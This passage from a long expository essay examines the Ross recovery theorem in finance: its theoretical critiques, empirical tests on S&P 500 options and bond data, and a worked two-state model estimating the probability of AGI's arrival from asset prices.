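Even when consumption follows a fixed trend, investors' preferences can produce a permanent component. Many finance models use recursive preferences, developed by Kreps and Porteus and by Epstein and Zin, in which investors care about today's consumption and, separately, about how uncertain their future looks. A dollar is then worth more to them when bad news arrives about later years, even if consumption has not yet changed. Borovička and colleagues study a case where the discount factor contains the value of the future in the state reached, divided by the value expected from the previous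 state. That ratio is a permanent component unless risk aversion is exactly one or the outlook is equally good in every state. With risk aversion above one, recovery exaggerates the chance of moving to a state with a poor outlook.

Ross states in a footnote that recursive preferences also satisfy transition independence, but the worked case is a counterexample. Transition independence requires a state's number to be the same whether the economy is entering or leaving that state. In the worked case, the number for entering a state depends on the value of the future in that state, while the number for leaving it depends on the expected value one year later. These two values are not proportional unless the outlook is equally good in every state.

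A third source is investors' distrust of their own forecasts. In some models, investors are unsure which probabilities are right and lean towards pessimistic ones, and Borovička and colleagues note that this also adds a permanent component.

To see how large the error could be, they turn to a well-known model by Bansal and Yaron (2004), in which the expected growth and the volatility of consumption both change slowly. Investors have recursive preferences and a risk aversion of 10. QuantEcon's lecture on the paper calculates the long-run averages that the different probabilities imply:

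| | Actual | Risk-neutral | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the predictable part of consumption growth (percentage points a year) | 0 | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| Average variance of shocks (actual = 1) | 1 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

Someone who believed the recovered probabilities would expect consumption to shrink in the long run, whereas actual growth in the model averages about 1.8% a year. They would also expect slow growth and high volatility to come together. The recovered averages are further from the true averages than the risk-neutral ones are, so an analyst would have done better to make no correction. Treating the recovered probabilities as beliefs also removes almost all of the risk premium on a claim to aggregate consumption, at every horizon.

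Borovička and colleagues present this as showing that the gap could be substantial, and leave whether it actually is as a matter for statistical evidence.

### Evidence from long-term bonds

The evidence comes from a link between the permanent component and bonds that mature in the very distant future. Under the stability conditions that Borovička and colleagues set out, the yearly return on such a bond is z(j) / [δ × z(i)], where z is 1 / h. In Ross's proof, multiplying state prices by this same return gives probabilities. The stochastic discount factor is therefore the permanent component divided by the return on a very long bond.

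If the permanent component is always one, any asset's payoff, discounted by the long bond's return, equals its price on average. No portfolio's expected logarithmic return, the rate at which reinvested money compounds over many years, can then exceed the bond's. In the disaster economy, the bond compounds at 6.7% a year and the best available portfolio at 8.0%, and the difference reflects the permanent component.

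Researchers can check this without a full set of option prices. Alvarez and Jermann (2005) and Bakshi and Chabi-Yo (2012) approximated the return on the very long bond and calculated the minimum size of the permanent component needed to explain other assets' returns. Both found it substantial. Ross himself notes that American shares have long outperformed fixed income, which is hard to reconcile with a long bond that no portfolio can beat.

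Based on such findings, Borovička and colleagues warned in a 2014 working paper that treating recovered probabilities as the true ones may "severely bias" estimates of risk premia, risk aversion and the welfare cost of economic fluctuations.

The evidence does not rule out Ross's interpretation, however, because it compares prices with what later happened, not with what investors believed. A measured permanent component can mean either that investors demand compensation for lasting risks or that their beliefs differ from the historical frequencies. Someone who defends Ross's assumption can choose the second explanation, but in the disaster economy they would have to say that investors are indifferent to risk and expect a disaster about every 20 years, when one comes every 50. Such an error is believable over a few decades, since disasters are rare, but less so over centuries.

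### Economies that keep returning to the same states

Several extensions keep transition independence but relax Ross's requirement that the economy have a finite number of states. Carr and Yu (2012) replaced the list of states with a diffusion, a quantity that moves continuously instead of jumping, and Ross notes that they established recovery when the diffusion is bounded. Borovička and colleagues add that the proof depends on reflecting boundaries, which turn the quantity back when it reaches its upper or lower limit. These boundaries remove the extra solutions that appear when consumption can grow forever, but they also mean that the quantity eventually returns to any level it has left.

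Without such limits, recovery in continuous time fails in general. Park (2014), in *Ross Recovery with Recurrent and Transient Processes*, notes that it still works if the state variable is recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning close to its earlier values under the real-world probabilities. Walden, writing on unbounded processes, also stresses recurrence. Qin and Linetsky show in *Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators* that at most one positive solution makes the variable recurrent, and note that Ross's finite economy is automatically recurrent.

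Volatility and interest rates are each plausibly recurrent, but several variables that each return to their earlier levels may never do so at the same time. Three independent random walks are the textbook example. According to *The Martin Integral Representation of Markovian Pricing Kernels*, when the state variable is not recurrent, an analyst has to supply both a discount rate and a set of weights on the possible solutions.

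Recurrence makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. In the disaster economy, years of growth and years of disaster both keep recurring and there is only one positive eigenvector, yet it gives 5.1% instead of the correct 2%. Borovička and colleagues give another example, a simple model with a constant interest rate and changing volatility. Exactly one solution keeps volatility stable, and it never matches the model's true process. Depending on the model's parameters, it is either the risk-neutral process or a third one. They conclude that conditions on the boundaries can make the solution unique but do not resolve the basic difficulty of identifying beliefs.

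In a separate paper, *Long Term Risk*, Qin and Linetsky (2017) drop the requirement that only the current state matters for the future. They still obtain a permanent component, defined through the prices of bonds of ever longer maturity, and like Borovička and colleagues, they interpret the resulting probabilities as long-term risk-neutral.

### Economies that grow

A more direct repair is to add the level of consumption to the description of the state, so that the method can see that investors are poorer after a disaster. In the disaster economy, z can then be consumption raised to any power, and the power plays the role of risk aversion. Every choice solves the equations. Four of the solutions for the same two state prices are:

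| Risk aversion | Chance of a disaster | Expected growth of consumption | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.935 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.954 |
| 4 (the true value) | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.980 |
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.012 |

The solutions now include the true one, but prices can't identify it. Borovička and colleagues suggest using outside information about investors' expected growth rate. Here, that rate would have to be known to within one or two tenths of a percentage point to distinguish a risk aversion of 4 from one of 6.

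They also propose "structured recovery", in which the analyst specifies the permanent component in advance, for example by assuming that consumption has lasting shocks and that risk aversion is 4. The state prices then determine everything else. The method allows for habits and other temporary influences on the value of a dollar without modeling them, but the answer depends on the assumed risk aversion, as the table shows.

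Assuming that shocks fade very slowly instead of lasting forever does not help. Recovery then has a unique solution in principle, but many other candidates come very close to fitting. QuantEcon's model of a growing economy on an eleven-state grid had the same weakness, since its answer came entirely from the edges of the grid.

Ross's own paper contains a second theorem that allows unlimited growth. The economy moves up or down in steps, and the chance of each step can depend on the last one. The theorem assumes that a dollar's value relative to today depends on the size of the step and not on the state from which the economy started. Suppose that, in the disaster economy, the chance of another disaster right after a disaster is 10% instead of 2%. The state prices are

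| | $1 next year if consumption falls | $1 next year if it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Price after a disaster | 0.239 | 0.815 |
| Price after growth | 0.048 | 0.887 |

The two prices in each column reflect the same value of a dollar, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the probabilities. A disaster is a fifth as likely after growth as after a disaster (0.048 / 0.239), and growth is 1.09 times as likely after growth as after a disaster (0.887 / 0.815). Both ratios hold only if the probability of a disaster is 2% after growth and 10% after a disaster, so the analyst can find investors' beliefs without assuming any particular risk aversion.

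Ross's original theorem, applied to the same prices, gives a very different result:

| Chance of a disaster | Actual | Risk-neutral | Original theorem | Second theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After growth | 2% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 2% |
| After a disaster | 10% | 22.7% | 25.4% | 10% |

Applying the original theorem here is worse than making no correction, as it was in the Bansal and Yaron model. The interest rate is 6.9% after growth and −5.1% after a disaster, when frightened investors are eager to save. Under the theorem, the low rate wrongly implies that a dollar is worth less after a disaster.

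Permanent shocks are therefore not always an obstacle to recovery. The second theorem works because the odds change from year to year and the value of a dollar takes the assumed form. If the odds never changed, the two rows would be identical and one of the equations would be redundant. If the odds changed only slightly, small errors in the prices would cause large errors in the answer. Recursive preferences would violate the assumed form, because the value of a dollar would then depend on how the future looked from the starting state.

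### Counting equations

*Generalized Recovery*, by Jensen, Lando and Pedersen, avoids estimating what prices would be if the economy were in a different state today. It uses only prices seen from the current state, but for many future dates, and places no restrictions on the probabilities for each date.

With S states and T dates there are S × T state prices, and each gives an equation. The unknowns are one discount factor, S − 1 marginal utilities (only their ratios matter) and S − 1 probabilities for each date, a total of

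1 + (S − 1) + (S − 1) × T = S × T + S − T.

There are enough equations if S is no larger than T. With two states and two dates, for example, there are four equations and four unknowns. Each further date adds S equations and only S − 1 unknowns, which leaves one more equation for finding the marginal utilities. Ross's method corresponds to S = T, and the two methods give the same answer when his assumptions hold.

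The approach no longer assumes that dynamics are constant or that the future depends only on the current state. It keeps Ross's assumption about the discount factor, which requires the value of a dollar to depend only on the state, not on the date or the path to that state. Jensen and colleagues consider this assumption more acceptable because many standard models share it, and say that constant dynamics are unlikely to hold in real data.

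By the same count, recovery is impossible in a growing economy that can always set a new high or a new low, because every extra date adds at least two states and the states outnumber the dates. Jensen and colleagues handle such cases by assuming that a few parameters describe marginal utility. Power utility has only one parameter, so recovery needs more than two dates, even if there are many states.

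This version works in an economy from Mehra and Prescott (1985) that has a permanent component, but it fails when growth is independent from year to year. In the original disaster economy, two disasters in a row have a state price of 0.048 × 0.048. The other two-year prices are also products of the one-year prices, so the equations for later dates add no information. Jensen and colleagues find the same failure in the binomial option-pricing model that practitioners use, where interest rates are also the same at every horizon.

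### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on the mathematics. Borovička and colleagues prove a general version of Ross's result and agree that state prices reveal beliefs if the permanent component equals one. Jensen and colleagues agree that recovery is typically impossible in standard models with growth without further assumptions. They object to the infinite horizon in the argument of Borovička and colleagues, because prices for a finite number of dates do not determine a unique split of the discount factor into its components. But the equation count leads to a similar conclusion without an infinite horizon.

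The dispute is about which assumption best describes the economy. Ross thought it natural that recovery would work if marginal utility had an upper limit, but wrote that theory alone could not settle whether it does. Borovička and colleagues find it "unattractive to exclude a rich class of models" with unpredictable long-run growth. Past data cannot easily settle the matter either, because a permanent shock looks much like one that takes a century to fade. Someone who thinks living standards always return to a known trend can accept Ross's probabilities as beliefs, but anyone who thinks some changes last, as those from transformative AI would, also needs an estimate of risk aversion or expected growth, or else odds that vary enough over time to make up for not having one.

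## Recovered probabilities tested on option and bond data

Some researchers have compared the probabilities recovered by Ross's method with the returns that followed. Others have used bond prices to check whether the permanent component of the stochastic discount factor always equals one, as the method requires.

### S&P 500 returns from 1986 to 2017

Jackwerth and Menner (2020) made the most thorough comparison of recovered probabilities with later returns. They used S&P 500 options on 380 monthly dates between April 1986 and December 2017. For each date they recovered a distribution for the return over the next 30 days, then noted where the actual return fell in it. If the distribution gave a 30% chance of a return no higher than the actual one, that month's percentile was 30. If the recovered distributions were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one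 month's percentile would not help predict the next.

They tested four versions of Ross's method, which differ in how tightly they restrict the unobservable state prices. They also tested two simple alternatives. One converts state prices into probabilities by assuming power utility with a risk aversion of 3, and the other uses the index's returns over the previous five years. The table shows p-values from three of their four tests. A p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the distributions were correct. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

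| Source of the probabilities | Berkowitz test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Knüppel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's method, any positive state prices | 0.001 | 0.020 | <0.001 |
| Ross's method, monthly interest rates between 0% and 11% | <0.001 | 0.049 | <0.001 |
| The same, with a single peak in each row of prices | <0.001 | 0.044 | <0.001 |
| Prices from the current state only | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
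| Risk aversion of 3 | 0.155 | 0.530 | 0.088 |
| Returns of the past five years | 0.763 | 0.663 | 0.832 |

Every version of recovery failed every test, and both alternatives passed. The results were similar when Jackwerth and Menner left out recessions, used fewer states or switched to weekly options.

The three more restricted versions predicted average returns that were 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points a month too low. The least restricted version got the average about right but did not predict which months would have higher returns. When its expected return rose by one percentage point, the actual return rose by only about 0.04 points. The restricted versions were better at predicting the variance of returns, but Jackwerth and Menner note that the VIX, a public index of the volatility implied by option prices, would have predicted it about as well.

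### Prices that no one trades

Ross's method needs state prices for moves that start from states other than the current one, which Jensen and colleagues describe as prices in "parallel universes". Option prices provide little information about them. If the index is at 1,000, the state price for a move from 600 to 650 has almost no effect on the price of any traded option, so a program searching for the best fit can set it almost anywhere.

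Jackwerth and Menner show the consequences on a typical day, 17 February 2010. In the least restricted version, monthly interest rates across states ranged from −98% to 576%, with a third below −20% and another third above 80%. These errors distort the recovered risk aversion.

When Jackwerth and Menner limited monthly rates to between 0% and 11%, the recovered probabilities were almost the same as the risk-neutral ones. The estimated prices also stopped matching the options. Implied volatility is the yearly size of index swings that would justify an option's price. The typical error in one-month implied volatility rose from 0.6 to more than 12 percentage points, compared with a typical level of 17%.

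To see how much of the failure came from errors in the data, they simulated economies in which each version of recovery was correct and then distorted the option prices. Only the least restricted version was very sensitive to distortions of up to twice the average gap between buying and selling prices. When distortions were as large as the average gap, the tests wrongly rejected the other versions less than 7% of the time, compared with 5% with perfect data. Small pricing errors can therefore explain why the least restricted version fails, but not why the others do.

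Noise can also help a method pass the tests. Jackwerth and Menner tried a machine-learning version that penalized high state prices, and chose the size of the penalty by checking the fit on prices they held back. The probabilities then passed all four tests, but the implied monthly interest rates on the same day in 2010 ranged from −62% to 6,207%. Jackwerth and Menner attribute the pass to noise and to the penalty, which automatically makes a dollar look more valuable after large falls and large rises. When they restored the limits on interest rates, three of the four tests rejected the method again.

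Audrino, Huitema and Ludwig (2021), in *An Empirical Implementation of the Ross Recovery Theorem as a Prediction Device*, found more favourable results with S&P 500 options from 2000 to 2012. Strategies that used statistics of the recovered distributions to decide when to hold the index outperformed those that used the same statistics from risk-neutral distributions. This is the best evidence that recovery adds information. However, Jackwerth and Menner point out that Audrino and colleagues also force state prices down and get a similar U-shaped discount factor, and that they did not test whether returns fitted the recovered distributions. A signal can be profitable if it rises and falls at the right times, even if the probabilities behind it are wrong.

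### Four estimates of one expected return

Jensen and colleagues applied generalized recovery, which does not require the unobservable prices, to S&P 500 options on the last trading day of each month from January 1996 to December 2015. They calculated state prices by two methods and described the value of a dollar with two kinds of curve, which gave them four recovered distributions for each month.

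All four should give the same expected return, but their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.35, compared with 0.98 for the recovered volatilities. This is unsurprising, because an analyst can estimate monthly volatility fairly well from risk-neutral probabilities alone, while the amount by which the expected return exceeds the interest rate depends entirely on the stochastic discount factor, which is hard to recover.

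If the recovered expected returns were correct, actual returns would rise one for one with them. The four estimated slopes were 0.63, −7.05, −1.01 and −0.57, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero, even with the financial crisis left out. Jensen and colleagues also rejected the recovered distributions with the Berkowitz test. They note that their implementation may be at fault, since it described the state of the economy by the level of the index alone.

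Mu (2022), in *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates*, explains why recovered probabilities that take account of market interest rates stay so close to the risk-neutral ones. In generalized recovery, the state prices for a date t periods ahead have to satisfy

p(1) × z(1) + p(2) × z(2) + … = δᵗ,

where z is the inverse of marginal utility, set to one in the current state. If the interest rate is the same at every maturity, the state prices for date t add up to the one-period price of a guaranteed dollar raised to the power t. Setting z to one in every state then satisfies all the equations, so the recovered probabilities equal the risk-neutral ones.

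Interest rates seldom differ much between maturities of less than a year. On 4 January 2019, the date of the worked example in Mu's *Ross Recovery Theorem, Risk-Free Rates, and Risk-Neutral Returns* (2025), they ranged from 2.4% to 2.8%, and the recovered probabilities were close to the risk-neutral ones. Using S&P 500 options, Mu again found that recovery did not match the market and added little to risk-neutral probabilities.

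Much of the conflict between studies comes from how they treat the interest rates in each state. Researchers who leave these rates unconstrained can get probabilities far from the risk-neutral ones, but the size of the gap depends largely on noise and on how they fit the prices. If they require realistic rates, they have little variation left from which to calculate risk aversion.

### The permanent component in bond prices

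Bakshi, Chabi-Yo and Gao (2018), in *A Recovery that We Can Trust?*, used options on 30-year Treasury bond futures to test the method's assumption that the permanent component always equals one. The 30-year bond stands in for the theory's infinitely long bond. If the assumption holds, the real-world probability of each return on that bond is its state price multiplied by the return.

For example, suppose the interest rate is zero and the risk-neutral probabilities of the bond gaining or losing 10% are 50% each. The real-world probabilities must then be 0.5 × 1.1 = 55% and 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, and the expected return must be 1%. Restrictions of this kind link the risk-neutral distribution implied by option prices to the average and spread of actual returns. Bakshi, Chabi-Yo and Gao rejected these restrictions with two statistical methods, and also rejected the assumption that the permanent component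 equals one.

Qin, Linetsky and Nie (2018), in *Long forward probabilities, recovery, and the term structure of bond risk premiums*, estimated the permanent component from US Treasury data and reached the same conclusion. Horvath (2024), in *Arbitrage-Based Recovery*, used American share and bond returns between 1947 and 2023 to estimate that the permanent component was at least 74% as volatile as the whole stochastic discount factor. This is close to the 77% or 78% that Alvarez and Jermann had found for 1946 to 1999. Like the earlier evidence from long-term bonds, these results do not rule out that investors held mistaken beliefs.

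### When the states are share prices

Horvath's main result, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025, is that researchers do not need to estimate the unobservable state prices if they define the states by the level of a share index. Ignoring dividends, the index's value today must equal the sum of its possible future values, each multiplied by its state price. This is Ross's equation Pz = δz, with z equal to the index level and δ equal to one. Ross proved that the equation has only one positive solution, so this must be it. Horvath deals with dividends by measuring payoffs in a unit that grows with them.

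The recovered stochastic discount factor is then the inverse of the index's return, whatever the option prices are. An investor with a risk aversion of one who held only the index would have the same discount factor. Horvath concludes that the other shapes researchers have recovered probably come from misspecified models, such as those that cut off extreme prices or allow only a few index levels.

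Horvath tested these probabilities on 317 monthly dates from January 1996 to May 2022, and none of seven tests rejected them at the 5% level. The table compares them with risk-neutral probabilities, which correspond to a risk aversion of zero, and with Jackwerth and Menner's alternative. The last row covers an earlier period than the other two rows.

| Risk aversion | Period | Berkowitz test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Knüppel test |
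|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1996–2022 | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1996–2022 | 0.340 | 0.179 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 1986–2017 | 0.155 | 0.530 | 0.088 |

The tests give some evidence against a risk aversion of zero but do not reject either one or three, even with decades of monthly returns from one of the world's most heavily traded markets. The risk premium on shares is roughly proportional to risk aversion, so it would be about three times as high at three as at one.

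Horvath's results don't support the assumption that the permanent component is constant, either. If it were, the recovered discount factor would equal the inverse of the long bond's return, but the correlation between the two from 1947 to 2023 was only 0.06. Horvath notes that a risk aversion of one would produce the same probabilities without any assumption about the permanent component.

### Martin's lower bound

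Martin (2017), in *What is the expected return on the market?*, uses option prices to calculate a minimum for the equity premium, which is the amount by which the expected return on shares exceeds the interest rate. He does not recover a full set of probabilities.

Let R be the return on the market, with a 5% gain written as 1.05, and let F be the return on a safe bond in the same form. M is the stochastic discount factor. The average of M × R is one, because an asset's price is its discounted payoff. It follows that

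expected R − F = (risk-neutral variance of R) / F − covariance of (M × R) with R.

Option prices reveal the risk-neutral variance. The covariance is not observable, but if it is zero or negative, the first term on the right is a lower bound on the premium. Martin calls this assumption the negative correlation condition. It holds if the value of a dollar falls quickly enough as the market rises. For an investor with power utility who holds only the market, M × R is proportional to R to the power 1 − γ, so the condition requires a risk aversion of at least one. At exactly one, the covariance is zero and the premium equals the bound. Horvath's probabilities therefore imply a premium equal to Martin's bound.

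The bound averaged about 5% a year and rose above 20% at the height of the 2008 crisis. With an interest rate near zero, a bound of 20% corresponds to a risk-neutral standard deviation of about 45% a year. Martin argues that the true premium is close to the bound, and his regressions of later returns did not reject this. The evidence is weak, however. Jensen and colleagues put Martin's measure into their own regression, where the slope should be one. They estimated a slope of 0.18 for the full period from 1996 to 2015 and 1.71 without the financial crisis.

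Unlike recovery, the bound needs only options of a single maturity on a single day. It requires no list of states, no prices from states that have not occurred and no assumption about the permanent component. But it relies on the negative correlation condition and gives only a minimum for the market's expected return. Martin needed a stronger assumption to calculate the probability that the market would rise or fall.

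Even the weaker condition is disputed. *The Options-Inferred Equity Premium and the Slippery Slope of the Negative Correlation Condition* (Bakshi, Crosby and colleagues, 2024) tests it with options on the S&P 500 and the STOXX 50, an index of large European companies. The tests favoured rejecting the condition, and the paper also constructs discount factors that violate it.

### Events that have not happened

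These tests work best for outcomes that recur often. Bakshi, Gao and Xue (*Recovery with Applications to Forecasting Equity Disaster Probability*, 2023) recovered the probability that the market would fall by more than 4%, 5% or 6% before the next options expired and found that it forecast falls of that size. Falls this large are common enough that an analyst can check whether they happened more often when the recovered probability was high.

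Larger falls are much harder to check. Ross's abstract lists the "probability of a catastrophe" among the things his theorem can recover. He estimated a 1.2% probability of a fall of more than 32% within six months, compared with 0.08% in his historical simulation. Jackwerth and Menner's sample covers about 63 separate half-years. The chance of seeing no such fall in that time would be 47% if the true probability were 1.2% throughout, and 95% if it were 0.08%. A sample without such a fall would therefore be only weak evidence against the higher figure.

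When an event has never happened, past data can only put an upper limit on its probability. An event with a constant 9% probability each year has about a 5% chance of not occurring in 380 months. A record of that length without the event is therefore compatible, at the usual 5% threshold, with any constant yearly probability from zero to 9%.

The percentile tests would also fail to detect a badly wrong probability for such an event. Suppose a recovered distribution gives shares a 0.5% chance of becoming worthless each month, or about 6% a year, when the true chance is zero. This error moves every other outcome's percentile by at most half a point. With 380 observations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects a distribution only if the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions of percentiles reaches about seven points.

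## Recovery applied to the arrival of AGI

Recovery needs only prices, not a record of past occurrences, so in principle it could reveal investors' probability of AGI before anything like AGI has happened. But Ross's proof requires that the economy can get from every state to every other, and AGI is probably irreversible. If the only two states are "AGI has not arrived" and "AGI has arrived", the economy can move from the first to the second but not back.

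A state that the economy can never leave is called an absorbing state. Ross says in a footnote that an earlier draft covered this case, but he gives no proof there. With two states, the calculation takes only a few lines. The derivation and numbers below do not come from a published paper. The derivation follows the steps of a two-state example in the *Online Appendix* to Jackwerth and Menner's study, except that in their example the economy can move in both directions.

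### The two-state calculation

Three prices describe the economy. Before AGI arrives, a is the price of a dollar paid next year if AGI has still not arrived, and b is the price of a dollar paid next year if it has. After AGI arrives, d is the price of a guaranteed dollar paid a year later, and a dollar paid only if AGI goes away again is worth nothing.

| | $1 next year if AGI has not come | $1 next year if AGI has come |
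|---|---|---|
| Price before AGI | a | b |
| Price after AGI | 0 | d |

As in Ross's proof, z is the inverse of the value of a dollar in each state, and the equations Pz = δz become

a × z(no AGI) + b × z(AGI) = δ × z(no AGI)

d × z(AGI) = δ × z(AGI).

If z(AGI) is positive, the second equation requires δ to equal d. The first then gives z(AGI) / z(no AGI) = (d − a) / b, which is positive only if d exceeds a. The recovered probability that AGI does not come next year is a / δ, so the recovered probability that it does is

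1 − a / d.

The equations have one other solution, in which δ equals a and z(AGI) equals zero. This solution is invalid because it implies that a dollar is infinitely valuable after AGI and that AGI has no chance of arriving.

The price of the AGI dollar, b, does not appear in the result, although a prediction market on AGI would quote that price. If b doubled while a and d stayed the same, the estimated value of a dollar after AGI would double and the estimated probability would not change.

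Ross's footnote is correct if his other assumptions hold. In that case, d is the discount factor and a is the discount factor times the chance that AGI does not come, so d is always larger than a. Prices with d below a would mean that at least one of the assumptions was false.

### Flat consumption before and after AGI

Suppose consumption is constant before AGI, jumps when AGI arrives and is constant afterwards. The discount factor is 0.98, and investors think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving next year. Then a is 0.98 × 0.70 = $0.686. Because consumption is constant after AGI, only the discount factor affects the price of a dollar next year, so d is $0.98. The recovered probability is 1 − 0.686 / 0.98 = 30%, which matches investors' belief.

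The recovered probability does not depend on the size or direction of the jump in consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, b is $0.074 if AGI doubles consumption and $1.176 if AGI halves it. The risk-neutral probabilities are 10% and 63%, as for the AGI contract at the start, but the recovered probability is 30% in both cases. An analyst would not need to know investors' risk aversion, or whether AGI would make them richer, to recover it.

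The method still works if AGI causes immediate extinction, which would make a contract on AGI worthless. Suppose 10 percentage points of the 30% are the chance that AGI arrives and kills everyone within the year. The prices a and d do not change, so the recovered probability is still 30%.

The jump in consumption is permanent, but it causes no error because consumption depends only on the state, with one level before AGI and another after. Borovička and colleagues allow for this exception, in which consumption is a known trend multiplied by a level that depends only on the state. By their formula, steady growth would also leave the probabilities correct if the rate were the same before and after AGI. The recovered discount factor would be too low, however, making investors look more impatient than they are.

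### Growth that changes when AGI arrives

Now suppose that consumption grows by 10% a year after AGI. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of an extra dollar is then multiplied by 1.1⁻² = 0.826 each year. The price d falls to 0.98 × 0.826 = $0.810, which implies an interest rate of 23%, and the recovered probability is 1 − 0.686 / 0.810 = 15%, half the true figure. If the true chance is 10%, a is $0.882, which is more than d, so the method gives no valid answer.

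The error depends on how much faster consumption grows after AGI than before. The table assumes a risk aversion of 2 and flat consumption before AGI.

| Consumption after AGI | d | Recovered if the true chance is 30% | If it is 10% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a year | $0.810 | 15% | No valid answer | No valid answer |
| Grows 2% a year | $0.942 | 27% | 6% | No valid answer |
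| Flat | $0.980 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Shrinks 5% a year | $1.086 | 37% | 19% | 12% |

When the probabilities and growth rates are small, the recovered probability is roughly the true probability minus the product of risk aversion and the extra growth. The method is therefore least reliable when the yearly chance of AGI is low. If investors put that chance at 3%, the method gives no valid probability once extra growth exceeds about 1.5 percentage points a year.

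The method goes wrong because transition independence allows only one discount factor for years in which the state does not change. The true factor for such a year is 0.98 before AGI and 0.81 after it, when investors are getting richer. The method yields 0.81 and applies it to the years before AGI as well, as if it reflected only impatience. With that factor, a price of $0.686 for a dollar paid next year if AGI has not arrived implies an 85% chance of receiving the dollar, so the method gives AGI a low probability.

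Growth after AGI is thus a permanent shock of the kind the critics describe. The permanent component, which is the recovered probability divided by the true one, is 1.21 in a year without AGI and 0.51 in the year AGI arrives. Nothing later reverses the 0.51, because the economy never returns to its state before AGI.

An analyst who knew both the growth rate and investors' risk aversion could correct the error, but recovery was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. The prices from which recovery gives a 15% chance of AGI fit a true chance of 15% if consumption is flat after AGI, 30% if consumption grows by 10% a year and risk aversion is 2, and 42% if growth is the same and risk aversion is 4.

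Extinction risk that continues after AGI has the same effect as growth, since it also makes people less willing to pay for a dollar next year. If consumption is flat but humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in each year after AGI, recovery gives a 22% probability of AGI when the true probability is 30%.

The method instead overstates the chance of AGI if the investors who set prices keep getting poorer after it arrives. A single loss does not cause this error, but *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models AI "singularities" that can recur, each cutting the typical household's consumption by 25%. With a 1% chance of a singularity every year, a risk aversion of 4 and no extinction risk, the method would estimate that chance at 3.1%. If consumption shrinks steadily by 5% a year and risk aversion is 2, the method would estimate even a one-in-a-million chance of AGI at almost 10%.

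### Two attempted repairs

One possible repair is to let the state record how long ago AGI arrived, so that the method can account for consumption growth. The state "AGI has come" then becomes an endless series of states: AGI came this year, one year ago, two years ago and so on. The equations for these states no longer determine δ, because any δ larger than a solves them, with z growing or shrinking by the factor δ / d each year. The recovered probability is 1 − a / δ, so the same prices fit every probability between zero and one. When a is $0.686, a δ of 0.98 gives the correct 30%, but 0.81 gives 15% and 0.70 gives 2%.

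This is a simple case of the general result in *The Martin Integral Representation of Markovian Pricing Kernels* for economies that do not keep returning to their earlier states. In this case, the only missing information is the discount rate.

A reasonable guess at that rate would be better than the rate the method takes from d. Without AGI, a year's discount factor is probably close to one. If it lies between 0.96 and 1.00, a price of $0.686 for the no-AGI dollar implies a chance of AGI between 29% and 31%. This estimate uses no prices from after AGI and no theorem, but it is much less useful for small probabilities. If the true chance is 3%, the price a is $0.951, and the same range of discount factors implies a chance between 1% and 5%.

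The other fix is to suppose that AGI could be undone, which restores Ross's condition that every state can be reached. Take the case with no valid answer, in which the true chance of AGI is 10% and consumption grows by 10% a year afterwards. Suppose also that consumption doubles when AGI arrives, and that each year afterwards there is a one in 10,000 chance that AGI disappears and consumption halves. The theorem now gives a unique answer, but it is far from the true probabilities. It implies a 0.015% chance each year that AGI arrives and, once it has arrived, an 8.2% chance each year that it disappears.

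The theorem uses the largest possible δ, which here comes from the years before AGI. With that δ, it can account for the low price of a guaranteed future dollar after AGI only if investors expect to lose AGI and a dollar will be worth much less to them when they do. In fact, a dollar would then be worth four times as much to them, because their consumption would halve. The theorem formally requires only a tiny chance of returning to the pre-AGI economy, but the economy would still spend thousands of years after AGI before returning.

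### Prices that exist only after AGI

Even where the formula is right, an analyst needs d, the price of a guaranteed dollar in a world that already has AGI, which nobody can observe today. Ross inferred such unobserved prices for shares from options with longer maturities.

For AGI, the equivalent would be two contracts, one paying a dollar next year and the other paying a dollar in two years, each only if AGI has arrived by then. The price of the second is a × b, for AGI arriving in the second year, plus b × d, for AGI arriving in the first. Dividing this price by b and subtracting a gives d.

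The division makes the result extremely sensitive to small errors in prices. Suppose the true chance of AGI is 3% a year, and AGI doubles consumption, which is otherwise flat. The one-year contract costs 0.7 cents and the two-year contract 1.4 cents. If the two-year quote is a tenth of a cent too high, the recovered probability is 15% instead of 3%. If it is a tenth of a cent too low, there is no valid answer. So b still matters in practice, because the richer AGI would make investors, the smaller b is and the larger the error.

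Options on a share index do not solve this problem. Ross defined his states by the level of the index, and a 57% rise could come from AGI or from an ordinary boom. His options also ran for only three years, and the interest rates they implied were relatively accurate only for maturities up to about one year. Few liquid options run beyond a few years, so most would expire well before an arrival that investors expect in a decade or more.

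*Notes on the yield curve* (Martin and Ross, 2018) shows that, under the theorem's assumptions, the recovered discount factor can also be found from the yield on an infinitely long bond, without the full table of state prices. In the two-state economy that factor is d, as long as d exceeds a, so an investor could then read d from a bond that trades today.

However, real bonds are far too short for this method. In the economy with a 3% yearly chance of AGI, a one-year bond yields 4.4% and a 30-year bond yields 4.1%, while the yield approaches 2.0% as maturity goes to infinity. An analyst who used the 30-year yield would recover a probability of 1.1%, and a 100-year bond would raise it only to 1.8%. Yields fall slowly because a long bond's price still depends heavily on the chance that AGI takes decades to arrive. Martin and Ross link how quickly long yields settle to how easily an economy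 gets trapped in some of its states, and an economy that reached AGI would never leave that state.

Their argument also requires that every state can eventually lead to every other and that the variables behind interest rates are stationary, meaning that they do not drift away permanently. In support, they quote the economist Jon Ingersoll's remark that interest rates were about 5% in Babylonian times, 4,000 years ago, and were still about 5%. That is good evidence about ordinary bond markets, but in the earlier example, AGI that raised growth to 10% a year would put interest rates at 23% and keep them there.

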